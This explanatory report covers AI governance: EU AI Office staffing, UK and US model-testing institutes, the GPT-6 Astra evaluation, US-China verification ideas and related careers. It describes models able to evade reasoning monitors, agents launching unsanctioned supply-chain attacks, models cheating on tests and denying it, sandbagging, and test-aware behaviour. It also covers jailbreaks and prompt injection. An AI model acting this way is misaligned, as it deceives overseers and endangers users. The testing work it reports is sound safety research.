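Others complain that the Commission is doing too little. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In November, three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use every power in the Act, up to removing models from the market. They also noted that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check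 them. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology worries instead that the AI Office will focus only on hacking and loss of control and neglect discrimination and privacy.

### Working on the EU's rules

All these demands fall on a small staff. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 employees in June 2026, and just over 40 of them, mostly people with technical backgrounds, worked in its AI safety unit. The Commission has since announced 38 more posts, as McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

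The AI Office needs people who can design a dangerous-capability test, read a company's security logs and tell whether a model report leaves out something important. It also needs lawyers, as the dispute over Article 2(8) shows. According to Forkast, the office set out to hire contract staff this year, including technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals.

These posts have been slow to fill. In 2025, Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed but far below what AI companies pay. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until the summer of 2026. Staff must also be EU citizens, which rules out many of the world's specialists.

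For an EU citizen with the right skills, these obstacles are partly an advantage, because they reduce the competition for jobs. One more person enlarges a safety unit of 40 by 2.5%, but the governance field as a whole by only about 0.2%. Early hires have already made the move. Jan Brauner came from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute. The main risk is political, since even a talented evaluator will achieve little if the Commission decides that a confrontation with Washington isn't worth it.

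People outside the Commission have also had a lot of influence. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code and took comments from roughly a thousand participants. They turned a few general sentences of law into detailed steps that most Western frontier developers have now agreed to follow.

Several of the drafters, including Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, now sit on the Scientific Panel, 60 outside experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can send the office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which may lead the office to evaluate a model. Members don't have to be EU citizens, and the European Commission lists several from the United States, Canada and Britain. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, five days before the public learned of the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Specialist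 firms can also work for the AI Office as outside evaluators, and a job at one may suit people who can't or don't want to become EU officials.

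## Government institutes that test AI models

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test AI models, but neither has yet given its institute the legal power to demand access to a model. The EU wrote a law first and is now looking for people who can do the testing.

The argument for hiring evaluators first is that a state can't regulate a model it can't test. Officials without their own evaluators have to take a developer's word for what a model can do, so they can't tell which dangers need a rule or whether a company has obeyed one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are.

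AISI's main tool is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release. If the testers find a flaw in time, the developer can fix it. The results also give officials some warning. In July 2026, AISI found that leading models anyone can download had about the same hacking skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So if a closed model shows a new hacking skill today, the government has perhaps half a year before criminals can download something similar.

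### The two institutes and their new names

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. It started small, with a budget of $10 million in March 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Bloomberg has described the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and early February 2024, and had more than 30 people on its technical team by May.

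Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one did so in February, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, the American institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This latest change probably means little, since it only follows the Trump administration's new name for AI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new name as part of an effort to shift the narrative.

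| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| Name in December 2026 | AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
| Main work | testing frontier models and safeguards, research on loss of control | testing for national security risks, voluntary standards, comparing American and foreign AI |
| Basis for testing | voluntary agreements | voluntary agreements |
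| Power to demand a model | none | none |
| Power to block a release | none | none |

The 2025 renaming came with a bigger change of focus at the American institute than at the British one. NIST's page *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* tells the American institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Britain's AISI has kept working on loss of control. In 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and its Alignment Project, which has £27 million from several partners, funded 60 projects. AISI is therefore a closer match for someone worried mainly about loss of control, if they are eligible to work there.

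The American institute has gained importance since then. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation. But the models named in the institute's recent public assessments are mostly Chinese, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Their developers publish the weights, so the institute can test them without being granted access.

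### Testing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, so being able to monitor it was very important. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of AISI's tests of one aspect of how well people could monitor it.

Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI runs automated monitors that check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Such a monitor works only if the model has to write its plans down, doesn't disguise them, and uses language a reader can follow. OpenAI gave AISI access to Astra before release, including some of its raw reasoning, and AISI ran four tests.

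The testers had Astra answer competition maths problems without writing any reasoning, and it could solve about half of those that take a person 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was under four minutes. When the testers told both models to follow a constraint on how they wrote their reasoning, Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%, though Astra's control weakened over longer stretches. The testers could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI supplies to users were missing.

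AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors or make any claim about how well people can monitor the model overall. The testers had little time and did not complete the tests in which a model acts over many steps, where monitoring matters most. They also warned that the maths result might be too high if Astra had seen the problems in training.

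There is little sign that these tests affected Astra's release. OpenAI mentions no resulting changes in its write-up of them. It had already put Astra under much stricter controls, including encrypting the model's files and monitoring all its work with tools, but it attributes these controls to the Hugging Face attack and its own assessment of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI had also found in its own tests that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The evaluation did give the public a useful second opinion on this known weakness on the day the model came out.

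On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which put malicious code into software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI had reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol and received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work. Both findings can be true because the tests were different. Anyone deciding whether to release Astra would have wanted to see both, but AISI's came 25 days too late to inform that decision.

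### What companies have fixed

Tests in 2025 led to clearer changes. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act on a user's behalf. An attacker could use them to take over a session and impersonate the user, and the testers' attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards that keep ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and OpenAI changed its product, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its filters.

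Anthropic has had similar help. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the testers built a system that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a fairly weak jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) into one that worked on many kinds of request. Anthropic then used the result to strengthen its defences.

Better access probably explains much of the difference between these cases and Astra. For the 2025 tests, OpenAI gave AISI versions of the models that do not refuse requests, let it read the safety monitors' reasoning, and worked with it over a sustained period. Under the American agreements of May 2026, developers may similarly supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.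 Without such access, testers can learn whether the safeguards held during the test, but not what the model could do if somebody broke them.

Safeguards have improved, though nobody knows how much the institutes contributed. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one. AISI has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

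Outsiders have seen only part of this work. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* criticized AISI for publishing only two detailed evaluations after testing 22 unnamed models. That criticism is weaker now, because AISI published assessments of the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full account of a working jailbreak would help attackers, but secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether a company fixed the problems testers found.

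### When a company withholds a model

Events in September 2026 showed how little AISI can do without a company's cooperation. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Stan traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted American systems secured first. The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the request the second blow to AISI within a month.

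The White House then reversed course, the Straits Times reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days and noted that only legislation could give AISI a right to see the models.

The episode suggests that AISI depends on the goodwill of the American government at least as much as on the goodwill of companies, which is the weakness critics usually point to. Even a British law might not have helped much, because a company facing both a legal duty in Britain and a conflicting request from the White House could delay its British release. AISI could still have tested the models once they were on sale, as any customer can, but without the deeper access that made its 2025 tests so productive.

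CAISI can't compel a company either, but other parts of its government can put pressure on companies that refuse. Earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. NIST also lists an agreement under which the institute supports the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy, so a company that refused testing might lose sales. This pressure can work quickly, but it depends on who is president, and there are no clear rules for companies to appeal to or testers to rely on.

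Neither institute can stop a release after a bad result. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives the usual defence, that the findings help companies strengthen safeguards and make better-informed decisions about release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that the institute does not want to impose requirements and hopes its work will feed into technical standards. Where testing is voluntary, there is a reasonable case for separating it from the power to block releases, because companies would probably share less if the testers could stop a launch. This argument has little force where the law requires access, as it now can in the EU.

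### How far to trust the results

A test can mislead even when a company cooperates fully. In July 2026 AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating may raise a model's score above its real ability. The opposite problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. After testing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to reliably catch covert sandbagging by the model. OpenAI had told the model to sandbag in those tests, so they show that it can sandbag but not that it tends to.

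Models may also behave differently if they know they are being tested, for example by behaving well only during the test. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment and found that, despite the institute's precautions, the agent could name the institute, identify one of the operators, and reconstruct a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Lack of time usually leads testers to underestimate a model. Evaluators normally limit how much computing power an agent can use on a task. When AISI raised those limits, the agents solved harder problems, so a rushed test with a tight limit may miss a dangerous skill that a patient attacker would find. The tests themselves can also be dangerous. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents in an AISI test tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source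 project. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until about the end of September while it tightened security (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

These problems weaken reassuring results much more than alarming ones. If testers see a model break into a system by legitimate means, they know it can. If they don't see this, the model may lack the skill, or the testers may have run out of time. Supporters of testing can fairly reply that this is a reason to hire more skilled testers, and that many of the problems are known only because AISI looked for them.

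### Evaluators outside government

Companies also give early access to private evaluators. METR is among the best known, and Apollo Research specialises in deception and related behaviour. For Astra, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a firm that tests how easily attackers can hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. OpenAI reports that with 15 attempts allowed per scenario, at least one attack succeeded in about 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27% for Sol.

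Private evaluators can hire faster than a ministry and pay higher salaries, but they also need the developer's permission, and a developer can set the terms, as OpenAI did for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Demand for these firms will grow now that the White House Accord requires six companies to hire outside auditors.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access and do more to build up this industry. They propose that AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. That would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient auditor. AISI already supplies some of the tools. In 2024 it released Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use. The software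 will remain useful whatever the White House decides about access.

### Technical governance as a job

The people who design and run these tests work in technical governance. According to 80,000 Hours, policy organisations are short of staff who can read a machine-learning paper or judge an evaluation report. Several experts told its advisers that one of the most useful skills is communicating between technical people and policymakers, for example by explaining to a senator's aide why model weights are hard to secure.

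Some of these jobs require much more technical knowledge than others. Someone who builds evaluations needs many of the same skills as a technical safety researcher, including programming and a working knowledge of machine learning. Someone who advises officials has to understand how developers build models but need not be able to train one. The advisers also say that a single widely read analysis of a specific problem can establish a newcomer's credibility. Some American jobs require citizenship and a security clearance.

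Technical staff earn much less in government and at think tanks than at frontier AI companies, and 80,000 Hours warns that the gap widens with seniority. It gives no figures, but the EU's AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. Jobs that depend on government funding or political appointments are also less secure. Even if a job survives, the work can change. A new administration rewrote the American institute's mission about a year and a half after its founding.

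The advisers' claim that there are far more open roles than qualified people is harder to check, because they don't say how many people apply for each post or how long posts stay empty. The hiring record is mixed. AISI recruited 23 researchers in about four months, some of its leaders came from DeepMind and Oxford, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical talent into government despite lower pay. This suggests that qualified people are willing to work there. The AI Office in Brussels has struggled to fill posts, but slow hiring and a citizenship rule account for some of that.

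In the United States, a lack of money may have limited hiring as much as a lack of talent. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads and computing (an invented but plausible figure), the American institute's first budget would have paid for only 40 people. There is probably a real shortage of people who combine strong technical skills with an understanding of government, but less of a shortage of good engineers who want to work at a famous institute. Applicants can learn more by asking an employer how long its last few vacancies stayed open.

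Joining early has sometimes led to a lot of influence. Jade Leung became AISI's chief technology officer in the first half of 2024. By the time the institute published its first report on AI trends in December 2025, she was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Few of her colleagues will rise that far, but a small technical team inside government has unusually direct access to the people who would have to write a law giving it stronger powers.

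## Agreements between the United States and China

Laws in California and Brussels have little power over what a Chinese company trains at home, and opponents of regulation use this to argue against binding American companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites reporting that technology lobbyists dissuaded Congress from strict safety rules by warning that the rules would give America's lead to China. China's government has also retreated from stricter proposals, amid talk that falling behind is the greatest threat to security. An agreement between the two countries would weaken this argument in both, but each would need some assurance that the other was complying.

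### The race as a game

Suppose each government chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back on dangerous AI or to race. The payoffs are invented, and the American payoff comes first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but talking may not be enough to get them there, because holding back is risky if the other might race. If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States can expect 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. An American president who thinks the chance is 50% should race, for an expected 2.5 instead of 2, and a Chinese leader with the same doubts should race too. Each country then gets 2 instead of 4, although neither wanted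 a race.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, because the winner expects lasting military dominance, racing has the higher payoff whatever the other side does (5 instead of 4, or 2 instead of 0). Only a penalty can change that, however much the two sides trust each other. If a side that cheats loses 4 points when caught, and inspectors catch half of all cheating, the expected penalty is 2. The payoff for racing alone then falls back to 3, and holding back is again worthwhile when the chance that the other side will also hold back is above two-thirds.

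The expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the chance of being caught, so if inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, the penalty would have to be 20 points to have the same effect. If there is no penalty, even perfect inspection leaves the payoff at 5.

Verification helps more in the milder game, where the problem is fear of being cheated. Good inspections give each side reason to put p above two-thirds. They also limit the damage if one side cheats, because the other can find out early and resume racing before it falls far behind. If that raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, the required p falls from two-thirds to one-half.

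Much therefore depends on which game the leaders think they are playing. Someone who believes that nobody could control a superintelligent system would put the payoff for building it first well below 3. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that the race has no visible endpoint and that China treats AI as a means to other goals, which would also make winning worth less. Convincing evidence about loss of control could, without any diplomacy, make an agreement easier to reach, and technical researchers and evaluators have to produce that evidence.

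The contest between the United States and China lasts for years, so the threat of a return to racing can also deter either country from breaking an agreement. That threat stops working if self-improving AI could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would probably start by counting chips. A treaty body could compare the records of the few chip producers with the chips it found in registered data centres. The count would be unreliable at first because smugglers have already moved an unknown number of Nvidia's chips into China. China would also have to open Huawei's production records.

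Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. This is difficult because a data centre that answers customers' questions can switch to training a new model, and companies don't want foreign inspectors reading their code. One option is to limit the connections between groups of chips, because training requires much more communication between them than answering questions does. Inspectors could check this limit by examining the cables, without seeing any code.

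Heat and power consumption can reveal undeclared sites. A site with 300,000 H100s would need about 420 megawatts, and satellite images would probably show its cooling equipment and power lines. Smaller sites are much harder to find. About 290 H100s running at 40% of capacity could perform 10^24 operations in 100 days using roughly 400 kilowatts, which is what a large supermarket might use.

People can report violations that instruments miss. Hiding a big project would require hundreds of engineers to keep quiet, and a treaty could protect those who talk and let inspectors interview staff in private. These measures would probably work better in California than in Shenzhen, where an engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors would be taking a much greater risk.

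Several ways of verifying an agreement are usable today, including satellite images, sales records, site visits and interviews, but most of the more discreet methods are not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attempt to fool them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the technology but adds that physical inspection can often replace it. A government that does not want to wait for tamper-proof monitors can therefore accept more intrusive visits instead.

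### A halt and a slowdown

Two detailed proposals show what such an agreement might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the stricter one. It would halt the development of more dangerous AI but let people keep using today's safe applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

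The draft sets low limits. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of capacity would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so anyone cheating with a cluster under the limit would progress very slowly.

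Better methods would weaken these limits. If they keep halving the compute needed every eight months, then in two years the 16-chip cluster could do in about seven and a half months what takes it five years now. The draft therefore restricts research too, although ideas are far harder to inspect than hardware. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that new methods could undermine it and that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

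In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which recommends a scenario called Plan A. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal by 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the deal would ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Life would still change very fast, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

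*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an outside summary, describes the plan's timetable. Developers scale up quickly under supervision in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s, when models match the most brilliant humans, so that researchers can work on alignment. Developers then deploy millions of copies of the models. The governments track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites. The plan allows one or two years to develop the verification technology, and assumes it would take about ten years for someone to secretly build enough computing power.

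The remaining 1.5% amounts to about 340,000 H100s, since ChinaTalk's estimate for China implies that the world has computing power equal to about 22 million. Someone who gathered those chips in one place could perform more than 10^27 operations in 100 days, over a thousand times MIRI's limit. But the site would need roughly 470 megawatts, so its power use and heat would probably reveal it. Plan A can tolerate missing chips because the projects it most needs to detect are huge, while MIRI's draft requires finding clusters small enough to fit in a back room.

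### Who keeps the lead

Even if verification worked perfectly, the two governments would still have to settle who stays ahead. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks Plan A fails on this question. The plan offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. Friedman expects Washington to reject those concessions. But Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment enforced through inspections.

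In the game, if mutual restraint freezes an American lead, the payoffs might be 6 for the United States and 2 for China instead of 4 each. China already gets 2 when both race, so it has no reason to sign. The total is still 8, so the United States could offer chips or technology to raise China's payoff to 3 or 4, but it would then be compensating its main rival for accepting restraint.

Supporters of a deal reasonably answer that the race may be worth much less than 2 to either side. If it is worth 0.5, because both countries would probably lose control of their AI, even an unequal deal leaves China better off. The deal would still need penalties, since China could get 3 by cheating. Friedman accepts that both countries could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but argues that a shared danger doesn't settle how to divide the gains. The disagreement is partly about how frightened leaders would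 have to be before they stopped arguing over shares, and the Cold War suggests they would have to be very frightened.

Chinese commentators have Friedman's worry in reverse. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. A commentator named Chen, quoted by Asia Times, doubts that Washington will compromise on what China "truly cares about", such as easing export controls.

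MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep those controls off the agenda. They want officials and engineers to share good practice on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating anything. This would make talks easier to hold, but if Chen is right, it would also remove China's main reason to offer anything.

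*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes another modest approach, "AI safety in parallel". A government that secures its own models or tests them for dangerous behaviour lowers its own risk even if the other side does nothing, so the approach requires neither trust nor inspectors. Parallel work can make the race less dangerous but won't stop it, because no government will accept a long delay without assurance that the other side will do the same.

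Chinese companies have recently done more safety testing and reporting. One analysis of 857 Chinese model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 found that developers had published a safety report for only about 31 of them (3.6%). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that since then, Tencent has published outside evaluations of its Hy4 model and DeepSeek has hired a third party to test whether V4 Pro could escape human control. In September, China's government added loss of control to its AI safety framework, though its officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. These steps are evidence against the claim that American caution would simply let a careless rival win, but a few months of better reporting is a small sample.

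### What governments have said and signed

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China and the United States were among 28 countries that signed its declaration, acknowledging that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to write safety frameworks. Later hosts gave safety less prominence. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. None of the four meetings produced a binding limit on any model, and the companies' promises in Seoul have probably changed more than anything the governments signed.

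The United Nations has a wider membership and even less power over frontier developers. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue includes countries without frontier companies, but it can't bind anyone. China has been much keener than the United States to work through the UN. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) treat Chinese diplomacy there as a challenge to American influence, so a proposal that gains support at the UN may become less acceptable in Washington.

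Direct talks have started slowly. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI safety then stopped until 2026, a gap that *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes as a two-year freeze.

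President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to new intergovernmental talks on AI, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced. The two sides had held a first session by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The most concrete result so far came from Xi's state visit to Washington that month, when both governments said they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this seventh among the visit's eight outcomes.

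The channel could be more useful than its place on the list suggests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company. If escaped agents attacked a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing might mistake the attack for an American military operation, and a quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel would only work if somebody answered, though, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The September announcement also doesn't define an incident, and California's experience shows that a bad definition can leave out a lot.

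Accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ considerably. China's official readout, quoted by Thorbecke, has one line on AI: the countries should strengthen coordination and keep AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported his warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

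Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

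| Date | What the two governments agreed | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | frontier AI could do catastrophic harm | a declaration signed by both |
| November 2024 | humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | official accounts of the meeting |
| September 2026 | to continue a dialogue and set up an incident channel | statements by both, in almost the same words |
| November 2026 | AI should stay under human control | China's readout |
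| November 2026 | humans should take part in military decisions | Bessent's interview |

Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but an official can't invoke an unwritten agreement against a general who wants to automate a weapon, and a later president may not know it exists. The agreement also leaves "major" undefined, so each military could decide for itself which actions count. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A single written sentence on military AI from that meeting would be a small but real advance.

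Britain wants to involve more countries. In a speech on 30 November 2026, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

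The G20 is a sensible place to pursue the compact because it includes both the United States and China and is much smaller than the UN. But it works by consensus, so Trump's opposition to global rules could reduce the compact to statements that no member disputes. Independent checks are the most important item to watch, since a promise of human control means little if outsiders can't test it. The compact is still a proposal, so this is a good time to offer draft language on incident reporting.

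### Which arms agreements are a fair comparison

Proposals for AI treaties usually borrow from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, took principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The nuclear treaty is a good comparison for chips, because inspectors track a scarce material that is hard to make. But it is a poor comparison for a bargain between the two leading powers, because it let five states keep their weapons and required everyone else to do without. A treaty that froze the American lead would similarly require China to accept the lesser position.

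The Chemical Weapons Convention deals better with a technology that has civilian uses. Its inspectors visit commercial factories that could make weapons, under rules that protect trade secrets, much as inspectors for an AI agreement would have to visit commercial data centres. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

The closest precedent for a deal between two rivals is probably the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each let the other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles within four years. Missiles, like chips, can be counted. Negotiations began in 1981 and took six years, including a breakdown of more than a year. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

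Restrictions on research look more like the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. This is the most worrying precedent for MIRI's proposed ban on dangerous research, because a few people working on an idea leave even less for inspectors to find than a biological weapons laboratory does. It also gives some support to concentrating on chips and data centres, whatever else an agreement covers.

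None of these precedents makes a deal by 2029 look likely. In about three years, the United States and China would have to go from having a phone line to allowing foreign inspectors into data centres. The missile treaty took about twice as long, and the governments that negotiated it had been negotiating arms control for a decade. Arms control sometimes moved fast after a scare, though. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and within a year the superpowers had a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Most of the foreign policy experts CFR surveyed also expect a serious AI accident to bring governments closer together.

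Working on a treaty may be a good career for some people even if the treaty is unlikely to be adopted. If a treaty had a 1% chance of adoption and would cut risk by 5 percentage points (both numbers are invented), its expected cut would be 0.05 points, the same as for the hypothetical audit law. The choice between them would then depend on how much one more person could contribute to each.

### Diplomats, China specialists and verification researchers

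One more person could plausibly add a lot, because the work needs combinations of skills that few people have. A diplomat who understands evaluations, or an evaluator who can take part in negotiations, could matter far more than another generalist. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to evaluate models with authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy and diplomatic coordination. MacCarthy and Schonander blame part of the failure in Geneva on the make-up of the delegations and want senior officials to bring real technical experts.

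American officials need China specialists to tell them whether a phrase in a Chinese readout is new, which ministry wrote it and whether companies will take notice. This work requires excellent Chinese and years of following the country's politics. Long residence in China or close contacts there can complicate an American security clearance, so someone aiming for a government post should look into this before moving to Beijing. People who can't get a clearance may do better at a think tank.

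Verification research suits engineers. The open problems include building chips that can prove what they have computed, making monitors that resist tampering, and confirming, without exposing the owner's secrets, that a data centre is not training a forbidden model. This work is useful under many different agreements, since the same device could help enforce a treaty, an export rule or a domestic licensing law. It also has to start early, because if the technology takes two years to build, a government that wants it after an accident will have to manage without it or accept cruder inspections.

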